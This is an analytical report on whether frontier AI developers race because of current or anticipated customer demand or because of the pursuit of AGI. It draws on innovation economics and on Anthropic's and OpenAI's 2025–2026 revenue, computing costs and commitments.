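# Market demand or the pursuit of AGI: what drives frontier AI racing

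## What racing is, and what it means to drive it

Frontier AI racing is competition among a few companies to build ever more capable general-purpose AI models, faster or at greater expense than any of them would choose without rivals. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, are companies that train these models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The developers and their critics agree that the sums involved are enormous but disagree about the reason for the spending. One explanation is that the developers are responding to market demand, as makers of software or aircraft do. Another is that they are pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, and selling products to fund the attempt.

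The dispute is hard to settle because the same model can fit both accounts. A developer trains a model, sells subscriptions to it, and publicly describes it as a step towards AGI, so the training bill is evidence for either motive. The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, an essay urging governments to block the road to AGI, points out that DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each started with the specific goal of developing AGI, and that most companies are honest about expecting profits. A company can have both motives, and knowing that it does doesn't help much in estimating how much it would spend if it had only one. Aguirre also repeats, at second hand, a report that OpenAI's contract with Microsoft defined AGI by the money it would bring in, with a threshold of $100 billion. If the report is right, the two companies had stopped distinguishing between building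 AGI and making money, at least for legal purposes.

### Tools, agents and AGI

AGI has no settled definition. In the broad sense, it is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Aguirre's stricter "full" AGI performs essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts and can learn new skills, which he concedes no single human can do. He uses weaker labels for systems at the level of a typical professional. A developer and a critic can therefore agree on what a model can do but disagree on whether it is AGI. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people in nearly all intellectual work.

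A narrow tool is an AI system built for a bounded task that does not pursue open-ended goals on its own. Examples include chess programs and AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. A general agent plans and acts over many steps across many kinds of task. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) write in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that the leading companies now aim to build general agents that can pursue goals across almost everything humans can do. On their account, agency comes in degrees, and a designer can keep it low by confining the system's knowledge to one field, limiting the actions open to it, or limiting how far ahead it can plan.

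Many products fall between narrow tools and general agents. Aguirre classifies advanced coding assistants as "Tool AI", a broader category than narrow tools because it includes general-purpose models, as long as people keep guaranteed control over them. As the same assistant is given longer jobs and less supervision, it gradually becomes more like a general agent.

### Going fast and racing

Racing means spending more or moving faster than a developer would choose to if it had no rivals. A small company that drops three months of testing because a competitor has announced a launch is racing, even if it spends little. A much larger company that would spend $50 billion even without competitors is moving fast but not racing. Nobody can observe what developers would have done without rivals, so any claim about how much racing there is relies on an estimate.

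Katja Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, a post for the research group AI Impacts, further distinguishes between many people building AI very fast and a situation in which building fast is each builder's best selfish move. She imagines chess champions playing aggressive chess at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. They are playing chess, but the incentives are not those of a chess tournament, and anyone there to win has chosen a bad strategy. Her title comes from a second image, in which several cities strain to haul wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies can do the same, though it is an open question whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. The fact that other cities are hauling in horses is a poor reason for a city to do the same.

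In an earlier essay for Time, Grace explained why AI might be such a case. In a classic arms race, one side could in theory get ahead and win, whereas with AI the winner may be the advanced AI itself. Whether rushing is worthwhile depends on factors such as how much safety a slower pace adds and how bad it is to come second, which formal race models are meant to quantify.

Grace is asking whether racing is justified. People who say that the race must be won use the claim to excuse serious harm to others and to excuse giving up on coordination, and both excuses work only if the incentives really are those of a race. This report asks what causes racing, and a cause need not be a good reason. If executives believe that the first company to reach AGI takes everything, that belief can drive racing even if it is false, and refuting it would not slow them until they accepted the refutation. Grace's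 whole argument could therefore be right and still leave open what drives companies to race.

Under this definition, there can be no racing without rivals, whatever customers or founders want, so rivalry almost automatically counts as a driver. The more informative questions are what the rivals are competing for and whether they would compete as hard if it were worth less.

### Customers now, customers later, and the prize

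"Demand" can refer to at least two of the things AI developers might be competing for, and people often stretch it to a third. Current demand is what customers pay for AI products today. Anticipated demand is the future sales that developers and investors expect and spend money in advance to meet. The AGI prize is the profit, power or standing, beyond ordinary product sales, that a developer expects from building AGI first.

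Estimates of what AGI would be worth are so large that they are hard to use as evidence. Aguirre describes the prize as a significant fraction of the world's $100 trillion of annual output, which companies would capture by automating human labour. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that human-level AI has a net present value (all its future gains, discounted to today) of about 10 quadrillion dollars. It is unclear how much of that the first developer would keep. Any budget is small next to 10 quadrillion dollars, so the figure is as consistent with a developer spending a billion a year as with one spending a hundred billion.

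A coding agent, an AI system that writes, runs and repairs software over many steps, shows how the categories overlap. Suppose a bank pays for one this month because it fixes bugs, which is current demand. The developer also leases a data centre with investors' money because it expects the bank to hand over whole projects in three years, which is anticipated demand. Meanwhile, the developer's engineers use the agent to write code for training the next model. AI systems already help to develop new ones, as Aguirre notes, and if the developer values this use because it brings AGI closer, part of the agent's worth belongs to the AGI prize. One training run produced the agent for all these purposes, so an accountant could divide its cost among them only by convention.

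Anticipated demand and the AGI prize are the hardest motives to tell apart. An agent that could do any office worker's job would have paying customers, and it would also be AGI on most definitions. A rough test is whether the payoff depends on arriving first. A developer that would earn back its money even if it came second was spending to meet anticipated demand, while one that would lose its whole investment by coming second was probably pursuing the prize.

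### An older argument about demand

Economists of innovation debated a version of this question decades before language models were sold. The demand-pull view is that firms see what customers will pay for and invent it. The technology-push view is that advances in science and engineering make possible products nobody had asked for, and markets form afterwards. The technology-push view is easy to apply to AI because training with more computing power reliably improves a model on many measures, so a larger model is the obvious next thing to try, whether or not customers have asked for one.

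The classic case for demand-pull is Jacob Schmookler's *Invention and Economic Growth* (1966). As F. M. Scherer (1982) explains in *Demand-Pull and Technological Invention*, Schmookler held that the ability to invent is widespread and responds to profit, so larger actual or potential markets attract more invention. Schmookler compared investment in up to 23 industries with the number of patents on equipment for each industry's use. Differences in investment statistically accounted for 85 to 92 per cent of the differences in patents, and an industry that invested twice as much drew roughly twice as many. Scherer repeated the exercise with 245 industries and nearly 9,000 patents and found a weaker relationship, with about 54 per cent of the differences accounted for in equipment and only 15 to 20 per cent in industrial materials. He remarked that Schmookler had evidently picked the class of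 inventions best suited to his theory.

By then, Mowery and Rosenberg (1979) had raised a more basic objection to the idea. In *The influence of market demand upon innovation*, they reviewed the studies that had concluded market demand was the dominant influence on innovation, and judged their findings seriously flawed and in many cases invalid. They argued that most of the studies defined "demand factors" so broadly that the term included influences that belonged elsewhere. Chidamber and Kon (1993), in *A Research Retrospective of Innovation Inception and Success*, summarise the problem as confusing market demand with endless human wants. Mowery and Rosenberg wanted a stricter standard, a demonstrable shift in the demand curve that a firm faces, which means that customers will buy more than before at the same price. Under the loose definition, every successful product counts as demand-driven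 because somebody wanted it, so no evidence could count against the theory.

The claim that companies build frontier models because the world has a boundless demand for intelligence fails in this way. On the stricter standard, current demand counts as market demand when sales rise at a given price. Anticipated demand is a forecast of such a rise, which can be checked later. The AGI prize is not market demand, even if people call it that, because there is no product yet and so no demand curve to shift.

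In the old debate, two American agencies each found that the main cause of innovation was the one it funded. *Policy and Innovation in Low-Carbon Energy Technologies* (Nemet, 2007) describes their dispute in the 1960s. The Department of Defense traced 710 events behind its main weapons and satellites and attributed nearly 95 per cent of them to a recognised defence need. The National Science Foundation, which pays for basic research, responded with a history of five technologies in which basic research dominated if one looked back thirty years. Researchers with less at stake also have trouble agreeing. Chidamber and Kon quote a British team whose members gave one another identical sets of facts about an innovation and reached different answers about where it had originated.

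Most economists came to accept that technology-push and demand-pull both matter, though the evidence does not always favour demand-pull. *Demand-pull, technology-push, and the direction of technological change* (Hötte, 2021) followed 307 American manufacturing industries from 1977 to 2012 and found support for technology-push as a driver of growth and innovation, but none for demand-pull. The data cover patents and factory goods and end well before the AI boom, so they cannot show what drives OpenAI. They are still a reason not to treat demand as the default explanation and require proof only of the others.

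### Three tests

The timing test checks whether the supposed cause came before the behaviour. Schmookler relied on it when he found that patent applications best matched investment from two years earlier, which suggested that market demand came first. In Scherer's data, the best match was with investment in the same year as the invention. He suggested that this might be chance, or that corporate inventors might see demand coming before it fully arrives. If a developer spent heavily before it had customers, current demand did not cause the spending, but anticipated demand could have. Founding documents are also limited evidence, because a company that set out to build AGI may now set its budgets for other reasons.

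The allocation test examines how a developer divides additional money between serving compute, which runs finished models for customers, and research compute, which is used for experiments and training. Schmookler's comparison across industries was a kind of allocation test, since it checked whether inventions went where buyers were investing. Coding agents again make the test harder to apply to AI, because research compute produces next year's product as well as the next step towards AGI. A large research share is therefore evidence against current demand as the driver, but it doesn't distinguish anticipated demand from the AGI prize. It is more informative when a developer holds back computing power from paying customers for work that no foreseeable product needs.

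The strength of a driver is how much racing would slow if that driver vanished and the others stayed. The removal test would measure this directly, and the other two tests are ways of estimating it. Nobody can run the removal test cleanly on a handful of companies, but history sometimes provides the reverse experiment, in which a cause is added. Nemet (2009), in *Demand-pull, technology-push, and government-led incentives for non-incremental technical change*, studied wind power, where government policy created a market worth billions of dollars. Filings of highly cited patents, the usual marker of important inventions, fell steeply just as that market appeared. So a large increase in demand failed to produce the most important inventions. The market depended on policy, though, and Nemet had argued in his thesis that firms discount rewards that depend on uncertain future policy, so wind inventors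 may have doubted that the demand would last.

### When either cause would be enough

The removal test can also mislead when someone applies it correctly. Suppose a developer is deciding whether to build a $10 billion data centre. It has enough customers to justify the building, and its founders want AGI badly enough to build it without them. Removing either the customers or the founders' ambition would not stop the project, so each cause scores zero on the test, even though removing both would stop it. Philosophers use the term overdetermination for cases like this, where more than one cause is sufficient for the same effect.

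Overdetermination is only one way two causes can combine. Nemet's thesis quotes Mowery and Rosenberg's view that push and pull are each necessary but not sufficient for innovation, so removing either one would stop it. The effects of two causes may also simply add up. The invented figures below show what the developer would spend in each case.

| How the causes combine | Both present | Without customers | Without the AGI aim | Without either |
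|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | $10bn | $10bn | $10bn | $0 |
| Both are necessary | $10bn | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| They add up | $10bn | $4bn | $6bn | $0 |

A driver's strength is what a developer spends with both drivers present, the first figure in its row, minus what it spends without that driver. Where the drivers add up, customers account for $6 billion and the AGI aim for $4 billion, and the two strengths sum to the total. Most people arguing about motives seem to assume this must always be so. Where both drivers are necessary, each has a strength of $10 billion, so the strengths sum to twice the actual spending. Where either driver is enough, both strengths are zero, because removing one leaves spending unchanged. All three developers spend the same amount when both drivers are present, so the size of their budgets cannot show which kind of developer each one is.

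A weak result on the removal test can therefore mean either that the driver has no effect or that another driver is enough to sustain the race without it. To find out which, we have to remove drivers in combination, at least on paper, and ask what effect each would have without the others. This matters for any policy that targets one driver at a time, including the proposal to meet the economy's needs with narrow tools. If a policy took away the customers and construction continued, that wouldn't show that customers never mattered, because construction might be continuing only because the founders are still interested.

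## What customers pay for

Revenue from customers has grown so quickly that current demand is a plausible driver of the race. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October, ahead of selling shares to the public. The prospectus reports revenue of $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024, $4.59 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. An amended version a week later added the third quarter, when revenue was $16.96 billion, more than in the previous six months, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026).

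The argument from these figures is that customers want more capable models and pay heavily for them, that this revenue covers the cost of building the next model, and that a developer that stopped improving its models would lose its customers. Revenue can fund racing without causing it, so the argument depends mostly on the claim that customers would leave.

### Who pays for the computing

In the first half of 2025, Anthropic spent about two dollars on computing for every dollar it earned, and investors covered the difference. A year later, it spent 55 cents per dollar earned, according to The Indian Express's *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).

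| Period | Revenue | Computing and infrastructure | Computing as share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | $1.16bn | $2.33bn | 201% |
| All of 2025 | $4.59bn | $7.3bn | 159% |
| First half of 2026 | $16.29bn | $8.95bn | 55% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $16.96bn | $9.86bn | 58% |

The computing cost for all of 2025 comes from a Wall Street Journal story that Mint carried, and the third-quarter cost from the investor-research site Sacra.

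Only part of Anthropic's computing goes to serving customers. By the estimates in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), serving paying customers cost $2.38 billion in the first half of 2026. That left Anthropic with 85 cents of each dollar of revenue, up from 12 cents a year earlier. After partners' fees and marketing, it had 66 cents, or nearly $11 billion in total, while computing for training, research and internal use cost at least $5.9 billion. So customers now pay for the next model as well as the current one. After other costs, including salaries, Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million. Its much larger net loss of $80.7 billion mostly reflects a $72.4 billion accounting charge on notes and other instruments that convert into shares.

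In the third quarter, Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026), it attributed the loss mainly to $5 billion of computing capacity bought on short-term contracts, which cost much more than multi-year contracts would have. Sacra notes that the quarter also included about $2 billion of charges for matching charitable donations. Anthropic maintains that its customers have consistently wanted more computing than it could supply. A company that pays a premium for capacity at short notice is probably responding to people who already want to buy, so these contracts are the best sign in the accounts that current demand causes spending. However, Anthropic runs its machines as one shared pool and does not disclose how it decides the split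 between training and serving customers, so some of the expensive capacity may have been used for training.

Most of the computing was ordered before there was enough demand to use it. Anthropic links its improved returns to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months in advance. That timing implies that it ordered the machines it was using in spring 2026 between late 2024 and mid-2025, when its highest full-year sales had been $386 million. Existing demand therefore can't explain those orders, which leaves anticipated demand and the wish to build AGI.

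The removal test also counts against current demand as the driver, at least over a few years. Muppidi and Hirsch (2026), in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement*, put the company's cash and readily accessible investments at about $132 billion at the end of June. At the third quarter's rate of spending, that would pay for more than three years of computing with no customers. But investors supplied most of the money because they expected customers, and they would be unlikely to supply more if the customers disappeared.

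### What 900 per cent retention means

Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900 per cent. This measure is what a company's customers from a year ago spend now, divided by what they spent then. Customers who have left count as zero, and new customers are excluded. A figure of 900 per cent means that those customers, as a group, now spend nine times as much as they did a year ago.

The average can hide large differences between customers. Suppose ten firms each spent $10,000 last year. This year four leave, five spend the same amount, and one raises its spending to $850,000. The group's spending rises from $100,000 to $900,000, so retention is 900 per cent even though nine of the ten firms left or spent no more than before.

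Anthropic's real customer base looks healthier than that. The number of customers who spent at least $100,000 over twelve months rose from about 950 to more than 11,900 in a year. They provided $12 billion, or 74 per cent, of revenue in the first half of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Eyes $40 Trillion Market as Revenue Surges Ahead of IPO* (2026). But spending is still uneven. Muppidi and Hirsch report that five customers, whom Anthropic does not name, supplied roughly a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of the year, and that many customers have no long-term contract and could cut their spending at any time.

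The retention figure also leaves out individual subscribers, according to *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了* (roughly, "Having read the prospectus, I finally know why Anthropic doesn't care about users", 2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. Anthropic's reason is that a fixed monthly price doesn't reflect changes in a customer's use. Anthropic's revenue rose about thirteenfold over twelve months, while its existing customers' spending rose ninefold. By a crude comparison that ignores the exclusion, existing customers probably account for about two thirds of the growth and new ones for the rest.

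A ninefold rise is also easier from a small start. A firm that went from a $10,000 trial to $90,000 of regular use counts fully towards the figure, but a firm that already spends $10 million is unlikely to spend $90 million next year. The 900 per cent therefore shows how fast companies adopted Claude in one year and is a poor guide to the next.

Retention also doesn't show why customers buy. Some of Anthropic's revenue comes from distillation, in which other developers use a model's outputs to help train their own. Asianet Newsable notes that the amended filing gives no further detail on how much. Anthropic has been trying to limit the practice. To the extent that the buyers were rivals, the race created the demand, and that revenue would shrink if the race slowed.

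### OpenAI's customers cover less than half its costs

OpenAI is a private company, so its results reach the public mostly through reporters. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) collects reports that revenue rose from $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $10 billion in the third, while the adjusted operating loss grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. OpenAI therefore spent almost $21 billion in the third quarter to earn $10 billion. Companies usually leave share-based pay out of adjusted figures, so the full loss may be larger.

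The share of costs that customers cover has been rising. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a newsletter drawing on press accounts of OpenAI's audited statement, puts OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $13.07 billion and its costs at $34 billion. Revenue therefore covered 38 per cent of costs that year, compared with a little under half in the third quarter of 2026, although the two figures may not count costs in the same way.

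OpenAI is the main problem for the view that current demand sets the pace. Anthropic's customers pay nearly all of its operating costs and OpenAI's pay less than half, yet both companies build frontier models. A developer can evidently race for years on money that does not come from customers. Current demand may have kept Anthropic in the race, but it cannot be a requirement for every developer.

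Reports of OpenAI's run rate conflict. A run rate is recent revenue scaled up to a year, often one month multiplied by twelve. At the end of September, Axios reported from unnamed sources that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion, but OpenAI later told investors that it had ended the month at roughly $50 billion. The lower figure is much more plausible given the quarterly total of about $10 billion. At $70 billion a year, OpenAI would have earned about $5.8 billion in September and only $4.2 billion in July and August combined, less per month than its spring average. At $50 billion, it would have earned about $4.2 billion in September and $2.9 billion in each of the two earlier months. An October report in The Next Web, which Dina cites, seems to have paired $50 billion for September with $70 billion for the end of the year, so the larger number may have started as a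 forecast.

The two companies also count some sales through cloud providers differently, which affects comparisons of their revenue. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026), the cloud company bills the customer for Claude, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. Anthropic counts the full sale as revenue and the fee as a cost, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. If a bank spent $100 through a cloud provider that kept $20, either company would receive $80. Anthropic would report $100 of revenue, while OpenAI would report $80 if it counted only its share.

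Cloud partners accounted for 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 per cent in 2023, so whether it subtracts their fees from revenue makes a visible difference. Those fees rose by $2.7 billion over the year, about a sixth of first-half revenue. If Anthropic subtracted them, computing would cost about 66 per cent of its revenue instead of 55, and its third-quarter revenue would be nearer $14 billion than $17 billion, still well ahead of OpenAI's.

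### Coding, office work, subscriptions and advertising

Anthropic's accounts divide revenue by how customers pay, which is only a rough guide to what they use the models for. In the first half of 2026, customers who pay by usage brought in $13.06 billion, or about 80 per cent, and subscriptions brought in $3.22 billion. The split in 2025 was similar, at 83 and 17 per cent. Subscriptions include both individual and company plans, so consumers must account for less than a fifth of revenue, and perhaps much less.

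The best evidence of heavy spending is for coding. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reached annualised revenue of $1 billion by November 2025 and $2.5 billion by February 2026, according to the investment firm InterCapital (2026). Anthropic's total annualised revenue was $9 billion at the end of 2025 and $30 billion early in the second quarter of 2026, so Claude Code's share in February was between a twelfth and a little over a quarter. Coding's total share was larger, because other firms build their own coding products on Claude, and what they pay counts as ordinary model use.

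In the third quarter of 2026, people on Anthropic's main corporate plan who did not use Claude Code, its coding tool, cost their employers less than $75 a month on average. The top 5 per cent of Claude Code users on the plan cost about 20 times as much, or up to $1,500 a month. By Anthropic's account in its prospectus, Claude Code changed the market's idea of what an AI system could do, which is a case of technology-push rather than demand-pull.

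Business agents for office work other than coding are newer. Anthropic released Claude Cowork, which reads files and carries out tasks across a worker's applications, as a preview in January 2026. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports the company's claim that people adopted Cowork faster than they had adopted Claude Code at the same stage. Adoption is a weak substitute for revenue here because the average office user spends little. If most current revenue comes from coding and most expected revenue comes from other office work, much of what people call demand for business agents is still a forecast.

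OpenAI depends more on consumers than Anthropic does. InterCapital puts businesses at about 85 per cent of Anthropic's revenue and describes OpenAI's mix as the reverse. The research firm Emarketer forecast that 36.6 per cent of American internet users would use ChatGPT in 2026 and 5.4 per cent would use Claude, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*. OpenAI does not publish accounts, so outsiders cannot divide its revenue between subscriptions, business sales and advertising with much confidence.

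Anthropic has no advertising business (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*), so free users of Claude produce no income directly. Anthropic counts the cost of their computing, which Tom's Hardware estimates at no more than $640 million in the first half of 2026, as a sales and marketing expense. It expects some of these users, especially software developers, to introduce Claude at the companies where they work.

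### Whether customers pay extra for the best model

Current demand for AI can drive racing only if customers reward the developer with the most capable model, or at least punish developers that fall behind. If customers were content with last year's model, a developer could stop training, continue selling that model and keep 85 cents of each dollar of sales.

In its prospectus, Anthropic tells investors that its success depends in large part on continuing to develop the most advanced models, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026). A company can face lawsuits for misleading investors in a prospectus, so the claim deserves more weight than a slogan, although lawyers also fill these documents with every risk they can think of. Sales are consistent with the claim, since more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old,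 according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Still, customers might move to a new model because it is cheaper for the same work, or because the developer is retiring the old one. Anthropic says that Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by about 40 per cent compared with Opus 5, which would attract even customers with no interest in extra capability.

Data from Vercel, a platform for software developers, are better evidence of a premium. Open models, which anyone can download and run, handled more than half of Vercel's text traffic in August 2026, up from 13 per cent in April, but Anthropic received nearly two thirds of the spending. Since Claude is not an open model, Anthropic's share of the traffic must have been below half, so customers were paying, at a minimum, nearly twice as much per unit of text for Claude as for other models. Many developers seem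 to send routine work to cheap models and pay much more for the tasks they consider hard.

Steep price competition puts pressure on that premium. Yeni Şafak cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open models trail closed ones by only about four months, and notes that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese firm Moonshot, costs half as much as Claude Opus 5.5. OpenAI cut prices fivefold in July, and Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by 20 per cent in September. If Epoch AI's estimate is right, customers could get the same quality elsewhere for less about four months after a developer stopped improving its models. This is the strongest reason to think that current demand speeds up the race, because a developer that paused could quickly lose customers.

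The price cuts also make it harder to apply Mowery and Rosenberg's strict definition of demand, which requires customers to buy more at the same price. The investment researcher Morningstar found that the price of processing text with AI had fallen by 97 per cent since the end of 2024. Lower prices may explain much of the growth in use. They explain Anthropic's biggest jump less well, since its revenue grew by 144 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, before either of the price cuts.

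In the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue growth fell to 47 per cent while OpenAI's rose from 18 per cent to almost 50. Anthropic added $5.4 billion of quarterly revenue, down from $6.8 billion in the previous quarter, and OpenAI added $3.3 billion, up from about $1 billion. Their combined increase was little changed from the previous quarter, which is roughly what one would see if customers were switching between them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the prospectus, blames Anthropic's slowdown largely on a period when its models were weaker relative to OpenAI's. He cites users' dislike of several Opus versions and the strength of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship.

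Other explanations fit the same numbers. Astra reached customers only in September, so it can account for only the last weeks of the quarter. Bloomberg, as summarised by Dina, attributes OpenAI's recovery to aggressive price cuts as well as new models and a push into agents. Anthropic was also short of computing, and a company that cannot serve everyone will lose sales to rivals whatever the quality of its models. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code and Anthropic's other products is nearing saturation. If billions of dollars did move between companies in a quarter, switching is clearly easy enough to allow it, but it is less clear that customers switched because of capability.

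### What users get for the money

A firm can pay for AI for some time before it knows whether AI is worth the price. McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that 40 per cent of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up their use of AI agents, compared with 27 per cent a year earlier. Only a minority of respondents reported any effect on operating profit, and their share had not grown since the year before.

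The survey is weaker evidence against AI's usefulness than it first appears. A company with $10 billion in revenue that spends $100,000 a year on Claude, enough to count among Anthropic's large customers, would struggle to detect the effect on its profits even if the money were very well spent. Competition may also force the company to pass the gains on to its customers as lower prices. On the other hand, managers have good reason to say that their AI projects are paying off, and most of those surveyed did not say so.

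Research on software development is closer to the uses that customers spend most on. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose findings MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no corresponding increase in downloads. Some of the extra code may have gone into maintenance or internal tools, which download counts would miss.

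About 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue depends on how much customers use its models, so it earns more when an agent writes three versions of a program and throws two away than when the agent gets it right the first time. Its revenue follows the 180 per cent figure for activity more closely than the 30 per cent figure for output. Customers who start measuring releases could decide that they are paying for too much activity.

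Forrester's *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*, a note for corporate technology buyers, reports that some organisations have already pulled back because of the cost of heavy use, and advises clients to resist long contracts. Forrester also expects Anthropic to prioritise cost efficiency over capability in Claude Code in the near term. If Forrester is right, cost-conscious customers will push Anthropic towards cheaper models, and current demand will speed up the race less than one would expect from the revenue figures.

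## What investors are paying for in advance

Cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google build most of the data centres that frontier developers rent. Their capital spending, which goes to long-lasting assets such as chips and buildings, far exceeds what AI customers pay. In The Business Times' *The trillion-dollar question behind the AI trade*, a venture investor compares Western AI revenue of about $200 billion a year with a forecast from the credit-rating agency Moody's that the big cloud companies will spend about $785 billion in 2026 and nearly $1 trillion in 2027.

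Builders of railways and chip factories also spend before they have customers, so we can't infer a motive from early spending alone. More useful questions are how large sales would have to become for the spending to pay off, and whether AI could earn that much without being AGI.

### How much revenue the spending needs

The Business Times column starts with capital spending of $1 trillion a year from 2027 and assumes that three quarters of it, or $750 billion, goes to AI. Accountants spread the cost of a server over its working life, a charge called depreciation. Spread over six years, $750 billion of equipment adds $125 billion of depreciation a year. Each further year of purchases adds another $125 billion, until depreciation reaches $750 billion in the sixth year and the first year's servers wear out.

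At Amazon's cloud business, other operating costs, such as power, staff and sales, are roughly twice depreciation. At that ratio, they would add $1.5 trillion a year to depreciation, for a total of $2.25 trillion. To keep 25 per cent of revenue as operating profit, the cloud companies would need $3 trillion in annual revenue ($2.25 trillion divided by 0.75). The table applies the same assumptions year by year and leaves out equipment bought before 2027.

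| Year | Depreciation | Other operating costs | Revenue needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $125bn | $250bn | $0.5tn |
| 2028 | $250bn | $500bn | $1.0tn |
| 2029 | $375bn | $750bn | $1.5tn |
| 2030 | $500bn | $1,000bn | $2.0tn |
| 2031 | $625bn | $1,250bn | $2.5tn |
| 2032 | $750bn | $1,500bn | $3.0tn |

The result for 2030 matches an estimate by the consultancy Bain that AI will need $2 trillion of annual revenue by then to justify its computing costs (reported in Fortune, 2026). Bain expected revenue to fall $800 billion short.

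How long AI chips last does not affect the final figure. If servers lasted four years instead of six, depreciation would still level off at $750 billion, but two years sooner. The ratio of other costs to depreciation has a large effect. Amazon's ratio comes from a general cloud business with many small customers, whereas a data centre full of expensive chips rented to one developer probably has lower overheads for its size. If other costs equalled depreciation, the revenue needed would fall from $3 trillion to $2 trillion.

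The $3 trillion is what the cloud companies must earn. Developers such as Anthropic pay them for computing and have to charge their own customers more than that. The column assumes that computing takes half of developers' revenue, so end users would have to spend $6 trillion a year. At Anthropic's third-quarter ratio of 58 cents of computing per dollar of revenue, they would have to spend about $5.2 trillion. Reaching $6 trillion from today's $200 billion within seven years would take growth of about 63 per cent a year.

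$6 trillion a year comes to $625 a month for each of the world's roughly 800 million knowledge workers. Some employers already spend more than that on AI for a programmer, but a standard business subscription costs $20 to $25. The column also cites a Bank of America forecast that by 2030 agents that take over whole tasks will do a tenth of the work in seven white-collar functions. The bank expects the companies selling them to collect only about 8 per cent of what that work is worth, or about $155 billion a year. The columnist concludes that AI must do things that are impossible today, such as finding cures for diseases, to justify the spending.

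The argument depends heavily on the 8 per cent figure. Anthropic values the world's knowledge work at more than $40 trillion a year. If AI instead did 30 per cent of that work, and its sellers charged half of what the work is worth, they would earn more than $6 trillion a year. That would require general agents that employers trust with long jobs, and it would change office work enormously. But people would still do 70 per cent of the work, so this would not be Aguirre's "full" AGI. The spending therefore seems to depend on AI becoming much more than better software, but not AGI in the strict sense.

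Most of the $750 billion a year assumed above is a forecast, not a fixed plan, and cloud companies can cut their orders if sales disappoint. Signed contracts are better evidence of what a developer expects.

### What Anthropic has promised to spend

Anthropic's October prospectus did not give a total for its computing commitments, so reporters made estimates. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, gave one of the lower figures. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) describes a MarketWatch estimate of up to $807 billion, which included both firm commitments and spending that might never happen. Anthropic then published a total of $895.4 billion on 2 November and raised it to $900.9 billion on 10 November.

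Much of this is binding. According to Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026), Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft even for capacity it doesn't use, and can cancel only if the supplier seriously breaks the contract. About $214 billion of the November total is less firm, because it depends on conditions such as financing and permits or comes with a right to terminate. Anthropic can end its deal with SpaceX, worth up to $120.5 billion, with 90 days' notice from March 2027.

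Anthropic's payment schedule shows how much growth the company is counting on. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027 and $451.6 billion in total before the end of 2030. The remaining amount, about $381 billion, averages $117 billion a year over three and a quarter years. If Anthropic continued to spend 58 cents of each dollar of revenue on computing, it would need about $200 billion in annual revenue to cover that. At the end of October, its annualized revenue was about $81 billion.

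Anthropic therefore needs sales to grow about two and a half times, after growing about ninefold since January. If growth stopped now, the computing bill alone would exceed revenue by about $36 billion a year. The contracts are thus a serious gamble on future demand, though the calculation does not depend on AGI.

Anthropic may well want superintelligence, but the contracts don't prove it, because the company could have signed the same ones if it expected only to sell a lot more of what it sells now. Cabot Wealth's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026), an investment newsletter, gives the popular reading that the commitments prove the company is going all-in on superintelligence, and quotes a Verge headline that describes the business plan as "Build God or die trying." The total looks less extreme given that half of it falls after 2030.

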